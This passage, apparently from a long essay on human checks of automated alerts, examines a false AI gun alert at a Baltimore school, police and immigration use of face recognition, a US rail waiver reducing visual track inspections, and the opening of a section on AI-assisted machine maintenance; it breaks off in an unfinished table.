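The 1 per cent figure is the share of alerts that required a call to the police, which is not the same as the share that showed real guns. The students' lawyers interpret it to mean that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false positives, but some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A camera might also correctly detect the holstered gun of a police officer at the school, which would not require a call. And a justified call might turn out to concern a toy.

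The positive predictive value therefore depends on what counts as a true alert. It could be well above 1 per cent if any object worth checking counts, but far below 1 per cent if only a gun held by someone who intends to use it does. The second figure matters more to an officer deciding whether to draw his own weapon.

A gun was already unlikely, and the cancellation made it much less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 forwarded alerts show a real threat. The reviewers wrongly cancel five of these and correctly cancel 9,405 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A cancelled alert then has a 5 in 9,410 chance of being real, or about 1 in 1,900, down from 1 in 100 before review. The principal treated the alert as if nobody had reviewed it, and even an unreviewed alert would have been weak grounds for an armed response.

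Under the rule used earlier for lift brakes, acting on a 1 per cent chance is worthwhile if ignoring a real threat is more than 99 times as bad as acting on a false one. Looking at the picture again easily passes this test, and sending an officer to look from a distance probably does too. Pointing guns at four teenagers is much harder to justify, because the harm from a false alert then includes the chance of killing one of them. If the probability falls to 1 in 1,900, ignoring a real threat has to be about 1,900 times as bad as acting on a false one.

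The best argument for acting before review is that a shooting can happen very quickly. At Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, a student fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old girl and wounding another student before he shot himself. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that Omnilert's system was running but did not detect his gun because no connected camera had a view of it. A two-minute review would make no difference in an attack that fast, because the police would arrive too late anyway, but in a slower attack the delay could lead to more deaths.

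The police could save those two minutes by leaving while the reviewers look at the image, much as an ambulance can leave before a dispatcher has confirmed a cardiac arrest. But this is safe only if a cancellation reliably reaches the officers, and at Kenwood the cancellation had not reached them after 17 minutes.

### A message the officers could have used

Everyone who had passed on the concern was relying on the same camera, but "a suspicious person with a weapon" sounds like an eyewitness report. It would have been better to tell the officers first that software had flagged an object on video and that nobody at the school had reported seeing a gun. They would then have known that the concern, though shared by several people, rested on one piece of evidence.

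The message would also need to give the alert's review status, including who had looked at it, when, and what they concluded. If the status were unknown, a dispatcher would have a reason to call the district's safety office before sending officers with guns drawn. At Kenwood, a dispatcher could also have asked the police department official who had helped cancel the alert.

The image should come with the time it was taken. The alert was 19 minutes old when the first officer arrived, and a real gunman could have been somewhere else by then. An Omnilert spokesperson said in The Banner that lighting and other problems had made the bag look like a gun, but declined to share the image, citing the company's privacy policy. Allen, who said the police showed it to him, thought it "looked like a bag of chips". The students allege that the responding officers had the image but did not review it before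 drawing their guns. If so, someone has to examine the image before the officers arrive, because sending it is not enough.

A cancellation is the hardest part to deliver because it has to reach everyone who has a copy of the alert. According to the students' complaint, the automatic cancellation notice went to the original recipients. That notice would not change a screenshot that someone later sent to an officer, who forwarded it to other officers. A link to the live alert would be safer if it displayed the cancellation prominently. The dispatcher's call to the safety office is cruder but would work no matter how the report reached the police.

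In the Ohio experiment, extra data did not help nurses recognise a wrong prediction. A cancellation should be easier to use because the officer only needs to know that people with the authority to judge the image found no threat.

### False alerts and lawsuits since Kenwood

In December 2025 a Florida middle school went into lockdown after a system from another company, ZeroEyes, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes employs analysts to confirm alerts before it notifies schools or the police. Those analysts apparently let this alert through, so better messages would not have prevented the lockdown. At Kenwood, by contrast, the district's reviewers were right, but the officers did not know it.

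Baltimore County officials say they have examples of Omnilert providing information that helped prevent harm, but Undark found little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented shootings in places like schools. Four of Maryland's 24 school districts were using AI video detection by October 2025, and six were considering it. The state's school safety centre is due to make recommendations in a final report by 1 December 2026.

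The four students sued on 17 November 2026. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their allegation that officials had introduced the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". They want damages and an order stopping the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. The defendants include Omnilert, the principal, police officers and the executive director of school safety, one of the three people who had correctly cancelled the alert.

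## Police and immigration officers using face recognition in the field

The officers who handcuffed Taki Allen at Kenwood searched him and found he had no gun. An officer on the street cannot confirm who someone is that quickly. Face recognition software can suggest an identity, but the person may have documents or an explanation that contradict it. Police forces and immigration agencies differ a good deal on what the officer should do when that happens.

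### From a photograph to a name

The software turns a face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for each stored photograph. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software reports a match only if the score passes a threshold the operator has set. Some systems return a ranked list of candidates for someone to study at a desk, while others show only the best match.

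London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses face recognition in two ways on the street. In one, live deployment, cameras scan everyone who passes, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on the scheme (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), if there is no match, the system immediately deletes the person's biometric data and blurs the face on the officers' screens. If there is a match, officers examine the two images and decide what to do.

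The Met also began a six-month pilot on 17 November 2026 in which 100 officers can photograph a particular person with a phone. The phone searches about a million custody photographs in about 25 seconds, according to LBC's *Facial recognition tech now on police phones*. Cybernews' *Met Police test new facial recognition app that identifies suspects within seconds* describes a demonstration on a journalist who had given the police his picture. The phone showed his photograph, his name, a custody number and a score of 8,900 out of 9,999, against a threshold of 6,600. Like the gun software's score at Kenwood, this score measures resemblance and does not reflect how many other people look just as similar, but an officer could easily read it as 89 per cent certainty.

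The number of false matches grows with the size of the database. If *f* is the chance that a photograph of a different person scores above the threshold, a search of *N* photographs produces *Nf* false matches on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. If *f* were one in 100 million, an invented figure, searching a million photographs would produce a false match about 1 per cent of the time. The American app Mobile Fortify has access to more than 200 million images, according to Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*. Searching 200 million would produce at least one false match about 86 per cent of the time. An agency can raise its threshold to compensate, but the software will then miss more of the people it should find, especially in bad light.

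A false match from a large database is also hard to recognise, because the software has picked the most similar face out of millions. If the person's own photograph is in the database, it will usually score higher than a lookalike's. The risk of a false match is greatest for someone who is not in the database, because any face the software returns will be wrong. An officer who sees only the best match also can't tell whether another face scored nearly as high.

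People find it difficult to compare similar faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues asked people to find a target among similar faces that an algorithm had picked from a large set of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, so practice alone had not helped them. Specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better.

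Seeing an earlier decision also affects how people compare faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were, and labelled some pairs with an earlier decision about whether they matched. The labels did not change how well the volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they moved the ratings a full step along the scale towards the labelled decision. It made no difference whether the volunteers thought a computer or a person had made that decision. An officer who reacts this way to a reported match will accept more matches, both true and false.

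Both experiments used photographs, and an officer who can talk to the person may do better. Decide-first design is hard to apply here because the officer sees the stored photograph only after the software has matched it. An app could show that photograph among several similar faces and have the officer pick the matching one, if any, before revealing the software's match. European law requires a second reviewer for some biometric matches, but this would help less if both reviewers looked at the same two pictures and knew the software's result.

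### Detroit's rule against arrest on a match alone

In Detroit, face recognition software wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photograph as a likely match for a man on 2018 security video from a watch shop, and the police arrested him. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that he settled with the city in 2024. *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, from the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented Williams, sets out the settlement's main terms.

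Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result. They also may not arrest someone based on a photo lineup that directly follows a face recognition search. Before they hold a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.

The rule on lineups may be the most important part. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit to lineups based only on face recognition leads. The software finds someone who looks like the thief, so a witness who is then asked about that person may honestly agree that he does. The police then appear to have two pieces of evidence, but both rest on the same resemblance.

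Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance that the software has found the thief, and that a witness would pick out the thief 60 per cent of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 10 per cent of the time, an identification raises the probability of guilt from 20 to 60 per cent. But if an innocent suspect would be a lookalike whom the witness would pick 50 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to about 23 per cent.

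The settlement also requires the examiners who run the searches to tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that makes a result less reliable. A detective who learns that the video was dark can give the match less weight. The officers at Kenwood had no such information about the image that led them to the school.

Detroit's rule suits the investigation of a past theft, because detectives usually have days to look for other evidence. The ACLU lawyer Phil Mayor said that they can take a lead and then do "old-fashioned police work" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Detroit Agrees to $300K Settlement in Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation Case*, 2024). An officer who has just received an alert about a passer-by has much less time, and the person would be gone before she found independent evidence.

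### London's live cameras

London officers compare the two images, decide whether to approach, and can ask questions before they arrest anyone. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests after live facial recognition deployments and counted 10 false alerts, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers did not stop four of the ten people. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner, Mark Rowley, said there were 12 false alerts "last year" among more than three million faces. None of the 12 led to an arrest.

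If each of the 962 arrests began with a separate correct alert, at least about 99 per cent of the alerts were correct, whereas very few of Baltimore County's gun alerts required the police. The rate is probably this high partly because a watchlist is much smaller than a national database and so contains fewer lookalikes.

The police also have a good case that the arrests matter. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* puts the force's total at more than 3,000 arrests since 2024, though LBC reported more than 2,500 when the same pilot began. When the total was about 2,100, the Met said more than 1,400 people had been charged or cautioned and it had arrested more than 100 sex offenders. In the year with 962 arrests, at most six people were stopped because of a false alert, so there were at least 160 arrests for each person wrongly stopped. The phones can help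 people too. On the first day of the pilot, officers used one to identify an intoxicated woman who had been walking into traffic, and then arranged medical care.

Some of those arrests would have happened anyway, and the results depend heavily on where the police put the cameras. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations with fixed cameras in Croydon, or one every 35 minutes over roughly 100 hours. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* describes a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations that took nearly 100 hours of police time. The trial scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false and led to no arrests. Crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with a year earlier, but that figure alone cannot show that the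 cameras caused the fall.

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts concerned Black people, a far higher proportion than their share of London's population. Ten cases are too few to measure a rate, and a fair comparison would also require data on the ethnicity of the people who walked past the cameras. The Met says independent tests by the National Physical Laboratory found its system balanced across ethnic groups at the thresholds it uses, which are at least 0.6 and typically 0.64.

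There are only about a dozen false alerts a year, so most officers will probably never deal with one. They will get little practice at rejecting a match while seeing many that turn out to be correct. This makes training more important, as in Bainbridge's last irony. But the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, found that the Met was not refreshing its training on live face recognition or officially recording how many officers had completed it (Biometric Update, *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*).

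Officers do not always let a person go when they doubt a match. In February 2024, the live system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, whom the police had bailed on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers who stopped Thompson near London Bridge doubted that he was the man on the watchlist, but still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he would not give his fingerprints. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment*, Thompson said that even his bank cards and passport had not convinced them.

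Automation bias does not fully explain this, because the officers had noticed that something was wrong. But after the alert, Thompson had to prove that he was not the person on the watchlist, and nothing he offered was enough. A clear rule about when to end a stop might have helped more than another warning that the software makes mistakes. For example, officers could be required to release someone whose passport shows a different name and date of birth from those on the watchlist, unless they have a specific reason to think the passport is false.

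Thompson settled his claim over the stop for a payment. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, also challenged the Met's revised policy, arguing that it left officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court dismissed their case on 21 April 2026, finding that the policy contains adequate constraints, as Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* reports. The judges stressed that they were not assessing the merits of the technology, so their ruling provides little evidence of how well officers check a match. Thompson said he would appeal. The government plans a specific law on police facial recognition and a regulator that could pause deployments, as Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports.

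### Mobile Fortify and the birth certificate

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gives its officers Mobile Fortify, a phone app that displays a person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration status. The app uses NeoFace, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC that London's Metropolitan Police also use on their phones, according to Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*. In the London pilot, officers must first exhaust other reasonable ways of finding out who someone is, and a potential match does not establish identity by itself.

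ICE officials have reportedly given a match much more weight. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said they told the committee that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He added, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien. This is an opponent's account of what officials said, not a published ICE rule.

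The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, has defended the app in more general terms. In The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*, a spokeswoman calls it a lawful tool that helps accurately verify identity and immigration status. *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, on the Croatian site tportal, cites The Guardian for the department's reply that the app uses a high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration databases. Neither reply covers what an officer should do when someone produces a birth certificate.

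| Arrangement | Photographs searched | What a match allows |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit investigations | A database that included driving licence photographs | Further investigation, but not an arrest or a lineup without other evidence |
| London live cameras | A watchlist | An officer decides whether to stop the person |
| London phones | About 1 million custody photographs | An officer weighs the match with other information |
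| Mobile Fortify | More than 200 million images | Disputed; by Representative Thompson's account, a "definitive" finding of status |

Other parts of the same department are more cautious. The privacy organisation EPIC (2025) and other campaign groups pointed out in a letter that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which developed the app, does not treat a match as definitive. If there is a problem with a match, both CBP and the agency that screens airline passengers check federally issued identity documents.

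An officer can reasonably doubt a birth certificate because it usually has no photograph to show that the person holding it is the person it names. A face match connects the person to a record, but the record may be someone else's, or it may be out of date if the person has since become a citizen. When the match and the certificate disagree, it makes sense to look for a third piece of evidence. The app can also search by fingerprint, which at least does not depend on two faces looking alike.

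If Representative Thompson's account is accurate, officers still have a choice, because they "may ignore" the certificate but are not ordered to. An officer who believes the certificate can let its owner go. But an officer who does not read it has not violated the agency's standards, and the citizen has no obvious way to make him read it.

Officials say the app has led to fewer detentions of people with legal status. That is possible, since a quick and correct identification could spare someone hours in custody, but nobody outside the government can check the claim because DHS has not disclosed the app's error rate. Officers had used the app more than 100,000 times by early 2026, so even one wrong match per thousand uses would mean about 100 misidentifications.

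At least two errors are publicly known. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's testimony about a woman whom officers detained in Oregon in 2025. The app returned two different names for her, both wrong. Because the names differed, the officers could tell without checking a document that at least one was wrong.

The other case comes from Mother Jones' *A knock on the window and a glimpse of America’s surveillance future* (2026). Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, a Somali American engineer who drives for Uber, was waiting for a fare at Minneapolis airport on 7 January 2026 when about a dozen immigration agents came to his car and demanded proof of citizenship. He had been a citizen since 2016, but he refused to show identification because he believed they were profiling him by race, and he began to film. One agent remarked on his accent.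 Another scanned his face, and by Abdullahi's account the app returned a profile for someone named Ali. DHS declined to answer questions about the incident.

Three pieces of evidence could have corrected the result:

- **His identification.** It would have shown a different name, but he did not produce it.
- **His citizenship record.** The government had naturalised him ten years earlier, but the agents could find that record only if they knew who he was.
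- **A second scan.** The agents tried again and still could not identify him, after which they gave up and left.

The agents never saw the first two, so those did not prevail. The failure of the second scan apparently did matter to the agents, so they do not seem to have treated the first match as definitive. By then people with cameras were watching them, and agents elsewhere may behave differently. A stricter rule about matches would not have prevented this stop, because the agents surrounded the car before they had any match.

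The courts have not yet settled how much a match should count. Illinois and Chicago have sued DHS, arguing that the app goes beyond the powers Congress gave the department to collect biometric data. Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE’s use of mobile facial recognition* describes a bill by Representative Thompson that would ban such apps except at ports of entry.

On 27 February 2026, Mustafa Kasubhai, a federal judge in Oregon, granted a preliminary injunction against ICE because the agency had probably made unlawful arrests without warrants, without first assessing whether each person was likely to escape. His ruling was not based on the accuracy of face recognition, but Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes a similar mistake shown in the evidence. Officers in the town of Woodburn saw a man get into a white van, ran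 its number plate and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list. They then followed the van without confirming who was driving it.

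## Railway track inspectors and automated measurement

In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety in the United States, waived a safety rule for railroads that measure their track automatically. Under the waiver, someone has to go to the spot and verify each defect the system finds. But the railroads may send inspectors out half as often, and inspectors find many defects that the system cannot.

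### What trains measure and what inspectors see

Railroads mount lasers, cameras and other sensors on locomotives and railcars to measure the shape, or geometry, of the track. Gauge is the distance between the two rails. Alignment is how far a rail strays sideways from its proper line, profile is how far it rises or dips along its length, and crosslevel is the difference in height between the two rails. Because the train's weight presses down on the rails, the sensors also detect faults that appear only under load.

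Much of this is sensor measurement rather than learned AI. In the simplest case, the software compares a distance with a limit and reports an exception if the track is outside it. One commuter railroad has used the technique since 1974, running staffed geometry cars under a similar waiver. The FRA's December 2025 list of its technology projects includes AI change detection and machine vision separately from its support for these waivers.

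Whether or not a measurement system uses AI, a railroad that has to respond to its reports must decide who can dismiss a report, how quickly someone has to act on it, and who looks for the faults that the system doesn't measure. A laser that measures track gauge precisely can't find a blocked drain, just as the lift technician's software couldn't detect the smell of a burnt brake.

Inspectors mostly drive along the track in a hi-rail vehicle, a road vehicle with extra wheels that fit the rails, and get out where something looks or feels wrong. They find damaged ties, missing fasteners, bad joints, worn switches and places where water has washed away the ballast. The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), the track workers' union, states that automated systems can detect only 26 per cent of track defects. But it also describes the other 74 per cent as a share of the defects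 that inspectors identify, which is a different figure because it leaves out any geometry defects that inspectors miss.

The number of defects is also a poor measure of danger. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 7 on BNSF Railway Track* (2023), track faults caused 97 reportable derailments on American main lines in 2021. Geometry accounted for 35 of them, a large share for a kind of defect that inspectors seldom record. Some of the other 62 had causes that inspectors also cannot see, such as cracks inside a rail.

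### The derailment near Joplin

Amtrak's Empire Builder derailed at 77 mph on a curve in BNSF Railway's track near Joplin, Montana, on 25 September 2021. Three passengers died and 49 people needed treatment. The NTSB blamed a combination of worn rail, a bolted joint that sank under passing trains, unstable ground and rails that had shifted out of line. Because the derailment had disturbed the track, investigators could not confirm that the wear, the joint or the misalignment had broken a federal limit by itself.

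Geometry cars crossed the curve five times between 17 July and 1 September and found no defects. An inspector who drove over it two days before the derailment also recorded none.

The last fault then developed within hours. The NTSB estimated from video recorded on passing trains that the rails were less than 1 inch out of line at 1:30 p.m. and about 2.9 inches out at 1:42, give or take an inch. The limit was 1½ inches. The Empire Builder derailed at 3:56. The NTSB concluded that the periodic inspections required by federal rules would probably not have caught this, and a monthly geometry run would have been even less likely to.

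A different kind of automation, the vehicle/track interaction monitor, might have caught it. Some ordinary locomotives carry these monitors, which sense how the track jolts the vehicle and can send a warning immediately. The last BNSF locomotive with one had crossed the curve five days earlier, before there was anything to detect. If the earlier trains that afternoon had carried them, BNSF might have had time to act. The NTSB recommended fitting the monitors to all trains on main lines.

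But the joints had been getting worse for much longer. The inspector had noticed a rougher ride through the curve after BNSF installed them in July. On 23 September he pointed them out to a supervisor riding with him, but they did not stop to look. He had not walked the curve since autumn 2020. The NTSB thought a recent walk would probably have shown him the deterioration, and that repairs might then have prevented the derailment.

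The inspector had little time to walk the track. On 23 September he was responsible for 126.8 miles of track and worked 13½ hours, so he would have had to average more than 9 mph even if he had done nothing else. He worked about 224 hours on 17 days that month. He had the formal authority to get out of the vehicle and knew of a reason to, but his workload took away much of his effective authority. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy urged track owners to give inspectors enough time, support and resources in *Track Issues Led to Fatal Montana Train Derailment* (2023).

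Both sides of the argument over automation can therefore cite Joplin, the railroads because the ordinary inspections would probably have missed the final fault, and the unions because the NTSB said that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track".

The NTSB also recommended that a critical alert from a monitor immediately impose a slow order, which is a temporary speed restriction. Only a person could lift the order, once someone had walked the track and made any repairs. Slowing trains in advance avoids many of the risks of sudden automatic braking. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* reports that the FRA had fully implemented only five of the 81 recommendations that the NTSB sent it from 2015 to 2024, and that three from Joplin were among those still outstanding.

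### What the railroads asked for and what they got

Federal rules require two visual inspections a week on busy main lines. In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body, asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to relax this requirement for railroads that also used automated systems to measure track geometry. The FRA granted part of the request on 5 December.

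| | Railroads' request | FRA's waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry runs | At least once a month | At least once a month |
| Time to deal with most geometry defects | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to deal with severe geometry defects | 48 hours | At once |
| Return to twice-weekly inspections | After two months over a defect limit | The week after exceeding a limit |

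If an inspector would always notice a particular fault, such as a missing bolt, it goes unnoticed on average for half the interval between visits. That is 1.75 days with two visits a week, 3.5 days with one, and about 7.6 days with two a month. The waiver doubles the average delay, and the railroads' proposal would have more than quadrupled it. The FRA said that once-weekly inspection had been the most common frequency in earlier tests and that railroads should demonstrate it widely before any further cut. The agency will reconsider after the first year, and the waiver expires after five.

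The FRA sorts track into classes, each with a top speed and its own geometry limits, which are stricter for faster classes. A geometry defect is a condition that would be acceptable only in a lower class. If the track would have to drop two or more classes, the FRA calls the condition a multiclass drop defect, which the table lists as severe.

Every exception the machine reports counts as a defect unless a qualified person reviews the data and finds it erroneous. For instance, the measured gauge may jump at a frog, the part of a switch where one rail crosses another, although nothing is wrong there. Hospitals that treat a sepsis alert as an order use a similar default, but an unnecessary trip to measure track is much less likely to hurt anyone than unnecessary treatment.

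Inspectors must then verify each defect in the field and report their own measurements, which also shows how often the system is right. *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), by the union BMWED, cites officials of the railroad CSX as saying that inspectors could not find 33 per cent of the defects the system reported. That suggests a positive predictive value of about 67 per cent, several times higher than that of the sepsis alerts.

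The true figure could be higher, because a failed verification does not prove that the system was wrong. A rail that sinks only under a train may look sound when the track is empty. Federal rules require inspectors to add this movement to their measurements, but inspectors have to judge it from marks and gaps. The waiver's conditions do not specify what a railroad should do when the inspector and the system disagree. A cautious railroad would keep trains slow until another run under load resolved the disagreement.

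### When the 24 hours start

A railroad has 24 hours to protect an ordinary geometry defect, by repairing the track or slowing the trains, and must protect a severe defect at once. Both deadlines run from when a qualified person reviews and validates the data, not from when the system measures the defect.

If a train records a defect at 6 a.m. on a Friday and nobody validates it until 8 a.m. on Monday, the railroad has until 8 a.m. on Tuesday to act. Trains may run over the defect at full speed until then, 98 hours after the measurement. The FRA requires railroads to review data promptly and without unreasonable delay, so it might well object to the weekend delay. But it set no limit in hours, so the railroad could dispute the objection.

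The review does prevent a faulty sensor from slowing trains across a whole district. The railroad could get the same protection by starting the clock at the measurement, or by slowing trains immediately and letting the reviewer lift the restriction. By the rule used earlier for lift brakes, if two in three findings are true, slowing trains is worthwhile as long as ignoring a real defect is more than half as bad as a needless delay. Unreviewed exceptions would be right less often. Even if only one in ten were true, slowing trains would be worthwhile as long as ignoring a real defect was more than nine times as bad as a needless delay, and some of these defects can derail a train.

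### How the inspectors come back

Under the waiver, a railroad must keep geometry defects at or below 2.0 per 100 miles tested, and severe ones at or below 0.1. It must calculate both rates by the Saturday after each geometry run. If either rate is too high, twice-weekly visual inspections automatically resume in the next inspection week, which starts on Sunday, and continue until both rates are back within the limits.

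For example, if a 600-mile run detects 13 defects, the rate is 13 ÷ 600 × 100, or about 2.17 per 100 miles. This is above the limit, so the inspectors return to their old schedule. With 12 defects, the rate would be exactly 2.0, and the railroad could continue with one visit a week. The limit for severe defects is much stricter, and a single one in 600 miles, a rate of 0.17, is enough to bring back the second inspection.

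This is a better safeguard than asking managers to notice that the experiment is going badly, because the inspectors return without anyone having to admit a mistake. The railroads had wanted the inspectors to return only after two consecutive months above the limits. The FRA refused, arguing that a figure above the limit already shows poor maintenance.

Railroads can still influence the figures by choosing how to group their lines. CSX put all of its roughly 4,516 miles of waiver track into one group. If it tested each mile once, it could have 90 defects and stay within the limit, even if 20 of them were on one 100-mile stretch, which is ten times the permitted rate. BMWED objects that such broad groups can hide local problems. But a large group also carries a risk for the railroad, because exceeding the limit brings back the extra inspections on every mile in the group.

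A railroad could also slow trains on a bad stretch just before a geometry run, because the rules allow rougher track at lower speeds, and then restore the speed without repairing anything. The FRA forbids this as manipulation of the data. It encourages railroads to slow trains early, as long as they keep the restriction until they fix the track.

The larger weakness is that the fallback counts only geometry defects. If fewer visits let loose fasteners and bad joints accumulate, neither figure changes until the rails move. Railroads must report their inspectors' findings and every derailment, and the FRA can pause the waiver at any time, but none of this automatically restores the more frequent inspections. A second trigger based on serious defects found by inspectors would help. It would have to account for the longer interval between visits, since an inspector who comes half as often will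 find about twice as many new defects per visit even if the track is no worse.

The fallback also depends on the railroad keeping enough inspectors. A railroad that had reassigned half of them after a year of good results could not easily double its inspections at short notice, and the remaining inspectors might be out of practice, as Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators.

### The case for fewer inspections

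Railroads report large improvements from automated measurement. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* describes a BNSF pilot that cut the rate of geometry defects by 63 per cent between Los Angeles and Chicago. The lawyer Matthew Leffler's *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* quotes an AAR spokesman who puts the reduction at 90 per cent in some cases. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the waiver, reports in *Automated Track Inspection Goes National* that a federal appeals court found the FRA's earlier refusal of a BNSF request "arbitrary and capricious".

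The railroads also argue that inspectors who make fewer routine trips will suffer fewer injuries and can spend more time on switches, joints and other places that need a person. The Joplin case makes this argument attractive, because an inspector who had to drive the line once a week instead of twice might have had time to walk the curve.

But the waiver does not require railroads to spend the saved hours on walking inspections. They could instead give each inspector more miles or employ fewer inspectors. Jared Cassity of the rail union SMART-TD expects the latter. In FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks*, he calls the waiver a business decision and points out that railroads were already free to use more automated inspection.

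By law, railroads could always run geometry systems as often as they liked, and needed a waiver only to reduce visual inspections. Better geometry results therefore support more measurement, but they do not show that fewer visual inspections are safe. The earlier tests cannot settle this, because several railroads kept visual inspections at or above the legal minimum throughout. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025), Duffy says the technology will complement visual inspections, though the waiver also lets a railroad drop half of them.

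The other claimed benefits may stay unproven. The FRA made it optional for railroads to collect data on whether the waiver reduces injuries, helps them find defects earlier or makes operations more efficient, and CSX chose not to.

TTD, a federation of transport unions, opposes any cut in visual inspections but considers the national waiver's conditions stronger than those of BNSF's earlier waiver. It regards them as the minimum for any such programme. BMWED supports a bill, the Secure Tracks Act, that would write twice-weekly inspection into law. Another proposal, the House Transportation Committee's *TITUS 294*, would give a qualified inspector sole authority to allow movements for repairs on track that is out of service. It would also ban waivers for any alternative method that fails to detect every recognised unsafe condition, a standard that visual inspection itself could not meet.

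### The first figures from 2026

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, BNSF on its southern lines on 5 April, and CSX on 1 July. BMWED, the union in the dispute, has summarised the defect counts that the railroads sent to the FRA, though its figures support the railroads on one point.

| Railroad and period | Found by inspectors | Geometry defects among these | Found by automated systems |
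|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF, before the waiver | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, before the waiver | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX, April, before the waiver | 252 | 0 | 60 |
| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | Not given | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month | About 610 | Not given | 90 |

Inspectors found far more defects overall, but only about 2 per cent of those BNSF's inspectors found before the waiver were geometry defects. The automated systems found more of the geometry defects at all three railroads. CSX's inspectors found no geometry defects in almost 57,000 miles of inspection, while its automated systems found 60 in less than half that distance. Each method mostly finds what the other misses, which is a good reason to keep both rather than exchange one for the other.

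Before the waiver, BNSF's inspectors recorded at least 42 severe geometry defects and its automated systems recorded only 10, which does not fit this division. The reason is unclear from the counts, but inspectors may have reached some places the systems had not covered, or found faults that grew between automated runs.

BMWED says inspectors also found defects on track that the automated systems had recently crossed. This is expected when the systems run monthly and measure only geometry, but it weakens the claim that they catch problems earlier. The union's complaint about missing data is more serious. It says Union Pacific and BNSF gave the FRA summaries instead of the full measurements, and that no Union Pacific group had complete automated coverage in the month before the railroad gave notice. Without the full measurements, outsiders cannot check whether a system missed a defect or the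 defect was not there yet.

Derailments will be the most important result and the easiest to misread. The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that four trains had derailed just west of Altoona, Pennsylvania, by the end of October. Two of those derailments, on 11 August and 23 October, happened after Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on that line on 2 August. The railroad says it has added automated inspections in the region without reducing visual ones. If so, the two derailments are not evidence against reducing visual inspections. Under the FRA's conditions, Norfolk Southern also could not use a good record on that line to support reducing them.

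## Maintenance technicians and AI diagnosis

A maintenance technician may have to switch a machine off, open it and reach inside to find out whether a diagnosis is right, whereas a track inspector can usually check a reported defect by measuring the rail in place. If the instructions for shutting down and opening the machine are wrong, the technician can be hurt while following them.

In a hypothetical case, a hydraulic press in a factory has begun to close slowly. An AI assistant on the technician's tablet searches the manual, reads the pressure sensors and concludes that a control valve is sticking. It gives him instructions to turn off the main electrical switch, lock it, unbolt the valve and fit a new one. The diagnosis is correct, but the manual was written before the factory added an accumulator, a vessel that stores oil under pressure. Turning off the electricity does not release the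 pressure behind the valve, so oil will spray out when he loosens the bolts.

A line missing from the AI assistant's advice has no physical effect until the technician starts work. Errors in the advice can have physical effects at four points in the job.

| Step | What could go wrong | Test on the machine |
|---|---|---|
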